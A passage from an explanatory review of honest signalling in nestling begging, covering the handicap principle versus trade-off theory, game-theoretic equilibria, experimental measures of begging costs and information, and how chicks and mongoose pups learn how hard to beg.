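The term in (x − x*) cancels what the chick would gain by obtaining slightly more than x*. The squared term ensures that x* is the best nearby outcome for the chick rather than the worst. D(n) is the effect of begging on a chick that begs honestly. If D(n) is negative, honest begging has an equilibrium cost, but D(n) can also be zero or positive, and changing it does not change the other terms. When fitness components multiply, as survival and mating success do in Grafen's model, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still have no cost or even benefit the signaller.

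In the square-root example, begging could have no cost up to the level that matches a chick's need and a cost of 1/2 for each unit of food beyond it. Honest chicks would then bear no cost. A chick with a need of 1 that begged for four units would bear a cost of 1.5 and end up with a total of 0.5, compared with 1.5 if it had been honest.

According to Számadó and colleagues, honest signals were costly in earlier models because of two assumptions: that the cost rises steadily with the strength of the signal, and that the signallers with least to advertise send no signal and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions guarantee that every signal has a cost. Grafen mistakenly treated this result as a general law of signalling.

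The two assumptions are plausible for begging, though. A chick uses little energy when it sits quietly, and stretching and calling take effort. The mathematics shows that honest begging can be harmless, but it doesn't identify anything in a chick's body or surroundings that would make begging harmless when the chick is hungry and harmful when it isn't.

### What remains of the handicap principle

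Számadó, Zachar and Penn reject the handicap principle and propose "signalling trade-off theory" instead. They define a trade-off as a relationship in which one thing cannot increase without another decreasing. Both things can be beneficial, rather than one a benefit and the other a cost. For example, a male that spends more time displaying may have less time to feed. On their theory, signals are honest when signallers in different conditions face different trade-offs, and deception is likely when they all face the same one.

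Deceptive signals can also be costly. Some parent birds put themselves in danger by pretending to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from the nest. Such displays are a problem for the claim that costly signals are reliable, but they are easy to explain if the benefit of deceiving the predator outweighs the danger.

The theory also distinguishes effort from cost. The energy a chick uses in begging counts as a cost in these models only if it makes the chick less likely to survive or breed. A chick that uses more energy may still benefit overall if it gets more food.

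Defenders of costly signalling can reasonably reply that the theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking a signal, whether or not honest signals cost anything. Biernaskie and colleagues, whom Számadó, Zachar and Penn quote, argued this in 2014. On this reading, the free-begging example is a case of costly signalling, since begging would cost a sated chick 0.15. The two camps then agree about when begging is honest and disagree mainly about what to call the explanation. However, Zahavi wrote that reliable signals "have to be costly", and the example contradicts that.

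There are also reasons to think that costs make signals more informative. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* accepts that cost-free, honest signals can be stable and sometimes leave relatives better off than costly ones. But it finds that cost-free signals convey relatively little information, especially when signaller and receiver are not closely related. In an experiment with blue jays that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) describe in *Maynard Smith revisited*, the birds' signals stayed honest when the cost of signalling was high and became dishonest when it was low. This shows that costs can enforce honesty, but not that honest birds have to bear them, because raising the cost of a signal generally makes a false one more costly too.

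The trade-off account is the better general theory, because it covers every case in the table above and the handicap principle covers only one. But it is hard to refute. If every honest signal must involve some trade-off, a researcher who fails to find one can always suppose it lies elsewhere. To test the theory, researchers must measure what signallers in different states would gain and lose by signalling differently, which is harder than measuring how much energy a display uses.

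### Costs and trade-offs in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the costs in a signalling game played by people. For *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) recruited 196 students in Budapest to compare the two explanations directly.

In each round, half the players were signallers and half were receivers. The computer made each signaller either high or low quality, using the neutral labels "blue" and "yellow", and only the signaller knew which. The signaller sent one of two arbitrary symbols, and the receiver then granted or refused them a resource. Signallers of both types earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same amount for granting it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. Players changed roles between rounds, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

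The researchers varied two things independently. One was the equilibrium cost: a high-quality signaller who sent the "high" symbol either paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. The other was the difference in price between the two symbols:

- With no trade-off, both symbols cost a given player the same.
- With a fixed trade-off, the high symbol cost every signaller 1,500 forints more than the low one, which was more than the prize.
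- With a condition-dependent trade-off, it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 more but high-quality signallers only 200 more, so only high-quality signallers could profit by sending it.

The trade-off had a large effect on honesty. Signals matched the signaller's quality 49% of the time with no trade-off, 56% with a fixed trade-off and 71% with a condition-dependent one. The equilibrium cost had no significant effect. Signals were honest 60% of the time when high-quality signallers paid to signal, 57% when signalling was free and 59% when they were paid to signal.

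Even the condition-dependent trade-off didn't produce full honesty. By the final rounds, more than 90% of low-quality signallers sent the low symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers sent the high one. Most of the remaining errors came from players who didn't send an honest signal even though they could have benefited from it. Receivers made the right decision 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. In the other two conditions, they did no better than chance.

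The experiment is good evidence that people respond to differences in what a signal costs different signallers, but it is a weaker test of the handicap principle than it looks. The equilibrium cost varied by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize. Where high-quality signallers paid without any trade-off, they paid 100 forints whichever symbol they sent. Számadó, Samu and Takács count this as a case in which the handicap principle predicts honesty, but Zahavi's argument was about the burden of a particular display, not a fee that a signaller can't avoid.

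Players also tried to signal honestly when they had no incentive to. With no trade-off, half the groups came to associate high quality with one symbol and half with the other, so the two tendencies cancelled out overall. Rotating the roles may have encouraged honesty, since every player spent some rounds as a receiver who would benefit from honest signals.

### When honest signals are worse than none

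An honest equilibrium isn't necessarily good for either side. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) compared the Sidney game's honest equilibrium with one in which nobody signals and the parent does what is best on average.

Suppose that a chick loses 0.1 by begging, the smallest loss that keeps begging honest, and that 60% of chicks are hungry. Without signals, a parent gains slightly on average by giving the food away, so it feeds every chick. A hungry chick gains 0.5 and a sated one 0.1, for an average of 0.34. With honest signals, hungry chicks get the same food but lose 0.1 by begging, and sated chicks get nothing, so the average falls to 0.24. Even if honest begging involved no loss, the average would be only 0.30, because sated chicks would still miss out on food.

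| Share of chicks that are hungry | Parent's best policy without signals | Chick's average gain: no signals | Chick's average gain: honest signals | Parent's average gain: no signals | Parent's average gain: honest signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never feed | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 60% | Always feed | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 80% | Always feed | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

When 40% of chicks are hungry, both sides benefit from honest begging, because without it the parent would keep all the food. At 60%, the chicks lose and the parent gains a little. At 80%, both lose. The parent's gain at 60% becomes a loss once the cost of begging exceeds about 0.133, because the parent shares genetically in that cost.

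The pattern arises because the signal's value depends on how many chicks are sated, but its cost does not. The cost has to offset what a sated chick would gain by begging, however many sated chicks there are. The signal is valuable because the parent no longer wastes meals on sated chicks. When nearly every chick is hungry, the parent saves few meals, but all the hungry chicks still bear that cost.

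Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same problem in Rufus Johnstone and Grafen's version of the game, in which the condition of both players varies continuously. Costly signalling left both players worse off than guesswork whenever their relatedness (r) was below about 0.816, as it is for parents and their young (r = 1/2). At r = 1/2, the donor's gain over never giving was about three times as large with guesswork as with signalling.

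Natural selection can still keep a population at the equilibrium where chicks beg, even though all chicks might do better if none of them begged. If parents feed only chicks that beg, a hungry chick that stays quiet goes without food. It is harder to explain how begging became established.

Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent-offspring conflict*, simulated the evolution of begging and feeding in Godfray's model. Populations that started at the honest signalling equilibrium soon moved away from it. The model also has an equilibrium in which chicks don't beg and parents provide as well as they can without information. A continuous series of equilibria lies between these two, in which only chicks below a certain condition beg, and fitness rises as fewer chicks beg. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour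 alone, but a population may not return to that equilibrium after small changes in both begging and feeding.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi obtained a similar result with pairs of computer programs that learned the Sidney game by trial and error. The signaller most often learned not to signal, and the donor learned either to give or to keep the resource regardless of the signal, depending on the payoffs. But in each run the signaller was either always in need or never in need, so a signal could not carry information about need. The result therefore provides little evidence about nests in which hunger changes from one visit to the next.

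### Pooling and partly honest signals

Biologists call it pooling when signallers in different states send the same signal, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Pooling is complete if no chick begs or if all beg equally hard, but it can also be partial. In *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998) showed that the equilibrium in which every state has its own signal is only one of many in the Sidney game.

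Partial pooling can make free signals honest. In the square-root example, suppose that chicks' needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that begging is free, and that a chick either begs or stays quiet. The parent gives each group the amount that suits its average need. With full siblings, chicks with a need below 1/6 do best to stay quiet, because the larger ration would take more from their siblings than it was worth to them. Everyone else begs. Begging then honestly signals a need above 1/6, but the parent can't distinguish a need of 0.2 from one of 0.9. With half-siblings, only chicks with a need below 1/14 stay quiet, so begging is even less informative. This fits the finding that free signals reveal less when relatedness is low.

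Graded begging can also fail to distinguish chicks in different conditions. Számadó and colleagues point out that begging in Godfray's model peaks at an intermediate condition, so a very weak chick could beg no harder than a fairly healthy one. The standard analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the chicks in the worst condition.

A hybrid equilibrium combines honest and dishonest behaviour. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes how one arises in the Sidney game when the cost of begging is too low to keep every chick honest. If parents trust begging, sated chicks start to beg. If too many do, parents do better to ignore begging, and then begging isn't worth its cost. When sated chicks stop, parents can trust begging again. At equilibrium, some sated chicks beg and parents respond only some of the time.

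In the worked game, this requires begging to cost less than 0.1 and fewer than half the chicks to be hungry. Suppose begging costs 0.05 and 20 chicks in 100 are hungry. All 20 beg, and so do 20 of the 80 sated chicks. The parent feeds half of the chicks that beg and none of the others. A sated chick that begs then has an even chance of gaining 0.1. On average this equals the cost of begging, so the chick does equally well whether or not it begs. Half of the begging chicks are hungry, and at that proportion the parent neither gains nor loses on average by feeding one.

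Begging is still informative here. A quiet chick is certainly sated, and a begging chick has a 50% chance of being hungry, compared with 20% for chicks in general. But the parent is no better off for responding to begging, because the loss from feeding sated chicks cancels the gain from feeding hungry ones.

Kane and Zollman used simulations to find out whether a fully honest or a hybrid equilibrium was more likely to evolve. They randomly generated 1,000 versions of the game, each with a costlier signal that could support full honesty and a less costly one that could support a hybrid equilibrium, and tried many starting populations in each. In the great majority of versions, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium more often than the fully honest one. Full honesty evolved more often only when the costlier signal had a low cost and the other had almost none.

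The simulations drew costs and benefits at random rather than from measurements of birds, so they can't establish how common hybrid equilibria are in nature. They also allowed only two states of need and no mutation. But they offer an explanation of honest-looking begging that doesn't require begging to be costly, which is useful because researchers have often measured lower costs than the handicap principle would suggest. Field researchers could easily mistake a hybrid equilibrium for honest begging with some random error, since hungrier chicks would still beg more on average. To tell the two apart, they would have to check whether equally sated chicks differ in how readily they beg, and whether parents differ in how readily they respond.

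## What begging costs and how much it tells parents

To find out which models fit real nests, biologists need to know what a chick would lose by begging harder and how much a parent can learn from its begging. They have been measuring the losses since the 1990s but only recently began measuring the information.

### Energy and predators

Chicks use little energy when they stretch and call for food. Moreno-Rueda (2006), in *Is there empirical evidence for the cost of begging?*, reviewed studies that compared chicks' oxygen consumption while begging and at rest. Begging usually raised consumption by less than 30%. Because each bout is short, house wren chicks used at most 0.25% of their energy budget on begging. They could also beg harder than they normally did, so exhaustion didn't limit their begging.

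Small amounts of energy could still matter, because a nestling puts only 13–28% of the energy it metabolises into growth. But the wrens' begging used at most 2.3% as much energy as their growth.

Loud begging might also attract predators. Researchers have tested this by playing begging calls at empty nests and comparing predation there with predation at silent nests. Calls of western bluebirds and tree swallows increased predation, but both species nest in holes and the experimenters used open nests. Calls of three open-nesting species had no detectable effect. The experiments also left out parents, whose alarm calls can silence a brood when a predator is near.

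Even if begging attracts predators, the risk may not keep chicks honest. A predator usually takes the whole brood, so a chick that exaggerates shares the danger with its quieter siblings. Moreno-Rueda concluded that the evidence could neither establish nor rule out a cost from energy use or predation high enough to keep begging honest. Moreno-Rueda considered only one cost well supported, the harm to a chick's relatives, and part of the evidence for it came from comparisons of relatedness that other biologists have since disputed.

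### Making chicks beg for longer

A more direct approach is to make one chick beg longer than its nestmate, give both the same food and compare their growth. Rebecca Kilner did this with captive canaries in 2001, and the chicks that begged longer grew more slowly. Later experiments gave mixed results. According to *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, the difference in growth was large in canaries, magpies and southern shrikes (0.81 to 0.98 standard deviations) but small in house sparrows, ring doves and tree swallows (0.06 to 0.19).

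Researchers then looked for effects on the immune system by injecting a harmless protein into the skin of a chick's wing and measuring the swelling. Less swelling indicated a weaker immune response. Four of these experiments show how much the designs and results vary.

| Species | Chicks | Begging in the high and low groups | Length | Growth of chicks made to beg more | Their immune response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
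| Southern shrike | 24 | 30 and 2 seconds an hour | 1 day | No difference on the same food | 35% weaker |
| Pied flycatcher | 40 | 51 and 3.4 seconds a meal | 1 day | Slower by day, made up overnight | Weaker |
| House sparrow | 81 | 360 and under 10 seconds an hour | 5 days | Worse condition from 48 hours | Weaker from 6 hours |
| Spotless starling | 58 | 97 and 27 seconds an hour | 2 days | No difference detected | No difference detected |

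The shrike experiment also tested whether extra food could make up for extra begging. The researchers took three chicks of similar weight from each of eight nests. One begged little, one begged a lot for the same amount of food, and one begged a lot and ate about 30% more. The extra food increased growth but didn't restore the immune response, which was still 31.9% weaker than in the chicks that begged little.

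The experiment compared moderate begging with almost none, so it can't show what happens to a chick that exaggerates, although the result looks like the net loss that costly-signalling models require. Even the chicks in the high groups begged for less than a third as long as wild shrike chicks, which beg for about 100 seconds an hour. The amount of extra food was also arbitrary, since nobody knows how much more a wild parent would bring.

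The flycatcher results may explain some of the disagreement about whether begging slows growth. In *Pied flycatcher nestlings incur immunological but not growth begging costs*, chicks that had begged more gained less weight during the day than those that had begged less, but they also lost less overnight, so the two groups were level by morning. An experimenter who weighed them only in the evening would have concluded that begging slowed growth.

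Short experiments can also miss costs that take time to appear. Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014), in *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, made some house sparrow chicks beg more than others for five days. Two shorter studies of the species had found no effect on growth, and this one found none in the first day and a half. After 48 hours, the chicks that begged more were in worse condition for their size. In the first immune test, their wings also swelled about 0.12 mm less than the other group's, and in a second test, begun on the fourth day, about 0.29 mm less. But these chicks had to beg for six minutes in every hour, so the results may reveal little about the cost of slight exaggeration.

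In *Oxidative Stress Mediates Physiological Costs of Begging in Magpie (Pica pica) Nestlings*, Moreno-Rueda, Redondo and colleagues (2012) found that magpie chicks made to beg longer grew more slowly and had weaker immune responses. By 2014, the evidence that begging weakens immune responses looked much more consistent than the evidence that it slows growth.

### An experiment that found no harm

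The most recent of the four experiments challenged that conclusion. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, argued that earlier researchers had confused the effects of begging with those of stress. In the sparrow experiment, for example, people roused the high-begging chicks every ten minutes and the others every half hour. Disturbance can raise corticosterone, a stress hormone that can weaken the immune response whether or not the chick begs.

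The team therefore carried both starling chicks of a pair to each feeding session together and played them the same recordings. One chick got its food as soon as it gaped, and the other had to keep begging for another 30 seconds. The second chick begged 3.7 times as long in each trial, and its hourly total was 1.7 times the average in wild nests. The team found no significant effect of the extra begging on growth, corticosterone or 12 measures of immunity and oxidative stress (damage from reactive by-products of metabolism).

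Parejo-Pulido and colleagues also pointed out that most earlier papers don't report whether the person measuring the swelling knew which chick had begged more. The concern is reasonable because the swelling is measured by hand, but the shrike paper does report that the measurer didn't know.

The starling result is good evidence that begging somewhat more than usual does no large, immediate harm, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The margin of error for the swelling test was about 0.15 mm either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the sparrows' first test. It would probably have detected one as large as the shrikes', about 0.4 mm, although swelling may not be directly comparable between species. The test also lasted only two days, which is how long the sparrows' condition took to deteriorate.

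None of these experiments measured how much a chick that has just eaten would lose by begging as though it hadn't, which is what matters most to the trade-off account. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suggest that vigorous begging might disturb a full chick's sleep or divert blood from its gut. This is difficult to test because full chicks don't beg voluntarily.

In one attempt to compare the costs and benefits of begging, magpie chicks received an appetite-stimulating drug. They got more food and ended up in better condition, which Moreno-Rueda took as a sign that the benefits of extra begging exceed its costs. But according to the shrike paper, the drugged chicks didn't beg for longer or stretch higher. They were only more likely to gape and be fed, so the drug may have brought them the benefits of begging without increasing the costs.

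### How much begging reveals about hunger

If begging costs little, it may also give parents little information, since models suggest that low-cost signals between relatives are relatively uninformative. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured how much spotless starlings' begging reveals about the time since their last meal. In 24 wild broods, they scored 934 feedings over the first three hours of the morning. They also brought two chicks from each of 25 nests into the laboratory, fed them every 45 minutes, and then played a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal.

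In the wild, the statistical evidence linking waiting time to begging was very strong, but waiting time explained only 7.8% of the variation in posture and 5.6% of the variation in begging order. The size of the last meal explained less than 1% of either.

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also calculated how much begging reduces a parent's uncertainty about a chick's waiting time. If all the waiting times were ranked from shortest to longest and divided into 100 equal groups, a parent that knew nothing about a chick would need about 6.6 yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, to find the right group. Seeing how high the chick stretches saves about 0.16 of a question, or 2.4% of the total. Begging order alone removes less than 1% of the uncertainty, and posture and order together remove 3.3–4.1%, depending on how the waiting times are grouped.

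Dividing the waiting times so finely makes begging look less useful than it is. Posture has only five levels, including not begging, so even a perfect code could remove no more than 35% of the uncertainty. A parent also doesn't need to know the waiting time to the minute.

But begging doesn't reveal much about broader differences in hunger. In the laboratory, chicks stretched fully in 19% of displays after a 30-minute wait, 36% after 60 minutes and 48% after 90 minutes. Without looking at the chick, an observer would guess which of the three waits it had just had correctly a third of the time. If the chick was fully stretched, the probabilities of the three waits would be 18%, 35% and 47%, so guessing 90 minutes would still be wrong more than half the time. On average, knowing whether a chick is fully stretched removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about its wait.

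The difference between 19% and 48% is nevertheless highly significant. A significance test checks whether chance could easily have produced an average difference, and with enough observations even a slight difference will pass. But a parent has to judge individual chicks from a few seconds of begging, so it matters how often hungry and less hungry chicks look alike. In the wild broods, they often did. The waiting times for pairs of posture levels overlapped by 76% on average, and those for the lowest and highest levels of begging overlapped by 64%.

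Begging can be consistently related to hunger without being very informative. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido compiled 33 earlier results, 32 of which showed that chicks stretched higher when hungrier. But this correlation doesn't show how precisely a parent could judge a chick's hunger from its stretching.

### What happens during a display

One reason for the overlap is that starling chicks in the laboratory typically reached their highest posture at the start of a display and then sank back through the lower ones. A half-raised chick might therefore be moderately hungry, or very hungry and already relaxing. As hunger increased, full stretching became more common and low stretching less common, but the proportion of displays that peaked at the level in between hardly changed.

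Calls added little information, since only three of their 11 features changed reliably with hunger. Hungrier chicks called for longer, the lowest frequencies in their calls were higher, and the pitch varied less. Twice as many features appeared to change when the analysis did not account for differences in how individual chicks responded to hunger. Earlier studies generally did not account for those differences, so some of their evidence that calls are informative may be spurious.

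The team then trained a computer program to guess a chick's waiting time, giving it more details of the display at each step. Most of the improvement came from the first two details, how quickly the chick called and how high it stretched. Adding the length of the whole display as the last detail improved the guesses again, but parents usually deliver the food long before the display ends. They may use its length to decide how much food to fetch next.

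Some measures of timing appeared far more informative, removing between 42% and nearly 100% of the uncertainty. These figures are probably inflated, because the analysis sorted at most 298 displays into 100 ranks, or about three per rank. With so few, all the displays in a rank can easily come from the same waiting time by chance, and the calculation counts that as information. The same measures explained between 0.2% and 6.4% of the variation, which is a more believable guide.

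Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that begging shows parents only roughly how hungry a chick is, as in the models where chicks across a range of hunger levels send the same signal. Begging may also work partly by attracting attention, because a chick that gapes first and stretches immediately is easy to notice.

A rough signal may be enough for a parent carrying one caterpillar, because the parent only has to find one hungry chick. If it misses the hungriest, that chick can beg again at the next visit. The result still needs testing in other species, especially those that nest in the open, where parents can see their chicks better than in a dark nest box.

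### Who controls the food

Even a clear relationship between hunger, begging and feeding doesn't show that parents use begging to judge need. In *Begging for control* (2002), Royle and colleagues discussed two explanations for this relationship: honest signalling, in which the parent controls who gets the food, and scramble competition, in which the chicks do.

Scrambling can produce begging that looks honest because a hungry chick has more reason to compete. Suppose two chicks put efforts e₁ and e₂ into begging, and the first gets the food with probability

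e₁ / (e₁ + e₂).

In a simplified example, two unrelated chicks compete for food worth 3 to the hungrier chick and 1 to the other, and each unit of begging effort reduces a chick's payoff by 1. At equilibrium, the hungrier chick puts in 9/16 of a unit of effort and the other 3/16. The hungrier chick begs three times as hard and gets the food three times out of four, as it would if the parent had assessed their need.

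The two explanations differ more clearly when one chick is stronger. Suppose the less hungry chick is so large that its effort counts three times as much as its smaller, hungrier sibling's. It still begs only a third as hard as the sibling, but now gets half the food. A parent that controlled the food and could read the begging would do better to feed the smaller chick, other things being equal.

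The wild starlings showed some signs of this kind of competition. Smaller chicks stretched higher than larger ones after equal waits and similar meals. Yet heavier chicks were more likely to be fed than lighter ones with the same posture and place in the begging order. This pattern fits a scramble, but it would also occur if parents preferred heavier chicks.

A chick's hunger can also affect how its siblings beg. In *Size matters but hunger prevails*, blue tit chicks begged for 4.5 seconds on average after going without food, compared with 2.4 seconds normally. Their siblings, which had not been deprived, also begged longer, for 3.5 seconds. This response makes begging a less reliable guide to a chick's own hunger. It suggests competition, although honest-signalling models that include sibling rivalry can also predict it.

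The two explanations have been hard to tell apart. Lichtenstein and Dearborn noted in 2004 that the models generally hadn't produced predictions that would distinguish them. Both explanations usually assume that harder begging is costly, so the weak evidence for costs doesn't favour either.

Parents may also differ in how actively they choose which chick to feed. Kilner's *Sex differences in canary (Serinus canaria) provisioning rules* found that canary fathers fed the chicks that reached higher. Mothers considered both reach and how intensely a chick begged, which suggests that they weren't just feeding the nearest mouth. Control may also be divided between parents and chicks, with parents deciding how much food to bring and chicks competing over who gets it.

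### Begging as a sign of quality

A parent that does control the food may not want to give it to the hungriest chick. When food is scarce, a weak chick may die even if it gets an extra meal, while the same meal could save a stronger one. Suppose an extra meal in a good season raises a weak chick's chance of survival from 10% to 30% and a strong chick's from 60% to 70%. The parent should feed the weak chick. In a bad season, the meal might raise the weak chick's chance only from 2% to 5% but the strong chick's from 30% to 50%, so the parent should feed the strong one.

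Vigorous begging could then signal quality, meaning a chick's prospects of survival, rather than hunger or poor condition. Biologists usually contrast signals of quality with signals of need, but if need means how much a chick gains from food, a strong chick in a bad season needs food more than a weak one, even though the weak one may be hungrier.

A second comparison that Caro and colleagues published in 2016, covering 143 species, suggests that this difference in environments matters. Parents tended to feed the chicks that begged most when conditions were good and predictable. In poor or unpredictable conditions, they paid less attention to begging and more to body size or physical features such as mouth colour. This supports the idea that parents in harsh conditions favour quality, but it is weaker evidence that begging itself advertises quality, because those parents often judged quality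 by other features.

Spotless starling parents may be responding to hunger, quality, or both when they favour the first chick to beg. Begging order partly reflects hunger, but in an earlier experiment that Redondo and Parejo-Pulido cite, hunger made chicks react faster only if the researchers had also challenged their immune systems, so a quick reaction may partly reflect a chick's health.

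## Nestlings that learn how hard to beg

Two equally hungry chicks may beg differently because different amounts of begging have brought them food in the past. Biologists have tested this mostly by feeding chicks by hand and controlling how much begging each meal requires.

### Hunger, evolution and learning

A simple equation separates past experience from the other influences on begging. Suppose a chick with hunger h begs at the level

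b = a + sh,

where a is its baseline and s is how steeply its begging rises with hunger. A chick that misses a meal begs harder because h has risen, while a and s stay the same. Learning changes a or s, depending on what the chick's earlier begging achieved, while evolution changes the values that chicks hatch with and the rules by which they learn. Learned begging is the difference that a chick's past success or failure makes to how hard it begs at a given level of hunger.

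Such differences can mislead a parent even if every chick begs harder as it gets hungrier. Suppose s is 1 for two siblings, but the first has a baseline of 0 and the second has a learned baseline of 1. If their hunger levels are 2.5 and 2, they beg at levels 2.5 and 3. A parent that feeds whichever chick begs harder then feeds the less hungry one.

Dor and Lotem (2009) compared siblings in *Heritability of Nestling Begging Intensity in the House Sparrow (Passer domesticus)* and found that the environment chicks shared affected their begging much more than their genetic origin did. This suggests that learning could have a large effect, but a shared environment includes the food supply as well as what the parents reward, so only experiments can isolate learning.

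### Equal food, unequal begging

*Experimental evidence for offspring learning in parent-offspring communication* (Kedar, Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues, 2000) gave the first clear demonstration that nestlings learn how hard to beg. The researchers hand-reared house sparrows and gave every chick the same amount of food each day. They fed one group when the chicks begged weakly, and the other only when the chicks begged hard and for a long time.

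The two groups grew at the same rate and weighed the same for their leg length, so they were probably in equal need. Yet the second group begged harder in standard tests when both groups were equally hungry. The chicks changed their begging within a few hours.

Kedar and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural nests, where hungry chicks tended to use postures like those that had previously brought them food. This is weaker evidence of learning, because a small chick may have to stretch high at every meal to reach its parent's bill, which would produce the same correlation even if it learned nothing.

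### Magpies and cuckoos

In *Feeding experience and relative size modify the begging strategies of nestlings*, Rodríguez-Gironés, Zúñiga and Redondo (2002) repeated the experiment with 52 magpies and 12 great spotted cuckoos. They housed the chicks in same-species pairs, with one chick on average 23 grams heavier than the other.

Each chick received its day's food in 14 hourly portions. An experimenter visited the nest one to four times an hour, a few minutes apart, and prompted both chicks to beg each time. One chick got nearly all of its portion at the first visit of the hour, and the other had to wait until the last. With 33 visits a day, the second chick had to beg about 2.4 times for each portion.

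On each of three days, the researchers fed both chicks at five in the afternoon and then filmed them begging without food 30, 60 and 150 minutes later. Magpies that had to beg repeatedly for their meals begged for longer in these tests (P = 0.003). When the chick that had to beg repeatedly was the larger of the two, it begged for longer than its nestmate, but when it was the smaller, the two begged about equally.

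The researchers conclude that chicks' social surroundings affect how they learn to beg. But the data fit a simpler explanation equally well, that persistence training and being the larger chick each lengthened begging by a similar amount. The two effects would add up when the larger chick received the training and cancel out when the smaller one did. If size had changed how much the chicks learned, the pair's combined begging should have differed between the two kinds of nest, and the researchers found no sign of that (P > 0.7). With only 13 magpie nests of each kind, however, they could have missed a modest effect.

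Another weakness of the magpie experiment, compared with the sparrow one, is that the feeding schedule affected the chicks' growth. Chicks that grew slowly might have begged longer out of need, but Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues found that size, food intake and body condition did not predict how long the chicks begged.

The cuckoos followed the same pattern as the magpies but begged for longer overall. Great spotted cuckoos are known for begging hard whether or not they have eaten, so it would be notable if they also adjusted to experience. But there were only 12 cuckoo chicks, in six pairs, and the paper treats their results as indicative.

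### Why hungry chicks keep begging hard

If chicks can learn to beg harder, we might expect parents to teach them to beg less by ignoring strong begging. In *Can hungry nestlings be trained to reduce their begging?*, Grodzinski, Erev and Lotem (2008) tried this in three experiments with pairs of hand-fed house sparrows.

In the first two studies, the chicks that were meant to learn to beg less were fed mainly or only for low postures. They did not lower their begging, even though low begging brought more food. Hungry chicks stretch high by default, so they hardly ever tried a low posture and couldn't learn that it would get them fed. Withholding food when they begged high also kept them hungry.

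In the third experiment, the chicks got food for any posture, high or low, and their begging became weaker. Feeding filled them up, and full chicks beg weakly. They then discovered that weak begging also brought food. Comparing rewards alone would not predict this decline, because strong begging brought food too.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose that a hungry chick begs weakly on only 1% of visits. After 30 visits, the chance that it has never tried weak begging is

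0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74,

so about three chicks in four would learn nothing about it, however well it paid. Now suppose that the chick gets enough food to be nearly full on half of those visits, and that when nearly full it begs weakly 40% of the time. The chance that it never tries weak begging falls to

0.99¹⁵ × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.0004.

Both chicks would get the same reward for begging weakly, but only the second is likely to discover it. Similarly, a language model that almost never produces the answers its trainers would reward is unlikely to discover the reward for them.

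Grodzinski and colleagues infer that parents probably can't quieten their young just by ignoring them, but might do so by responding as soon as possible. This depends on having enough food, because a parent that responds promptly but never fills its chicks gives them little chance to try weak begging.

House sparrow chicks also often beg when no parent is there to feed them. In a 2007 study summarised in Arnon Lotem's *Publications with abstracts*, up to half of begging events happened with no parent at the nest. When a parent did come, chicks begged at least 80% of the time. The study suggests that young chicks have trouble recognising a parent's arrival and beg at the slightest sign of one, because missing a meal is worse for them than begging for nothing. If missing a meal were 20 times as harmful as begging for nothing, a chick would do best to beg whenever the chance that a parent had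 arrived exceeded 1/21, or about 5%.

These complications make begging hard to reproduce with standard models of learning. *Evolution of learning and levels of selection* (Lotem and Biran-Yoeli, 2014) simulated families in which both the chicks' learning rules and the parents' responses could evolve. Conventional reinforcement-learning rules performed poorly under nest conditions. A rule designed to match the experimental results on chicks worked better and evolved successfully. Relatedness affected which learning rules spread but had a negligible effect on how hard the chicks begged or how steeply their begging rose with hunger. Although this result comes from a simulation, it is another reason to doubt that relatedness alone can predict begging.

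Failure may sometimes lead chicks to beg less. Lotem changed the number of barn swallow chicks in each nest, then tested their begging in the laboratory when they were equally hungry. At first, chicks in greater long-term need begged harder. But as the chicks grew older, the neediest ones, small chicks from large broods, begged less than their condition would predict. They still begged less after a day in a different brood, where they grew better. They may have learned that begging brought them little, something the sparrows in the 2008 experiments did not learn. But Lotem also considers it possible that begging is a greater strain on these chicks, or works less well for them.

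### Begging to different adults

How much a young animal gains by begging harder also depends on the adult it begs from. Banded mongooses are small African carnivores that live in groups, and each pup usually attaches itself to one adult, its "escort", which feeds it. In *Strategic adjustment of begging effort by banded mongoose pups*, Bell (2008) altered how hungry pups were and found that they begged at a higher rate when they were hungrier. Escorts in good condition seemed to respond more to extra begging, and pups paired with them increased their begging more. Escorts also seemed more responsive to female pups, which increased their begging more than males did.

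In a second paper, *Receiver identity modifies begging intensity independent of need in banded mongoose*, Bell (2008) temporarily removed some pups' escorts. Pups that joined another adult begged less, even when they were measurably hungrier. These adults also gave less food for the same amount of begging. Bell concludes that the pups begged less because begging brought them less food, although wariness of an unfamiliar adult might also explain this.

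A short calculation explains why a pup might behave this way. Suppose that begging at level b brings a pup with need n a benefit of 2kn√b, where k is the adult's responsiveness, and costs the pup b. The pup does best when

b = (kn)².

A pup with a need of 1 begs at level 4 to an adult with a responsiveness of 2, and a pup with a need of 2 begs at the same level to an adult with a responsiveness of 1. An observer who knows only the begging level can't tell which pup is needier. Each adult can still interpret a pup's begging correctly if the adult's responsiveness is fixed and its behaviour is adapted to that responsiveness, because the begging it receives then rises only with need. The difficulty arises when someone compares begging addressed to different adults.

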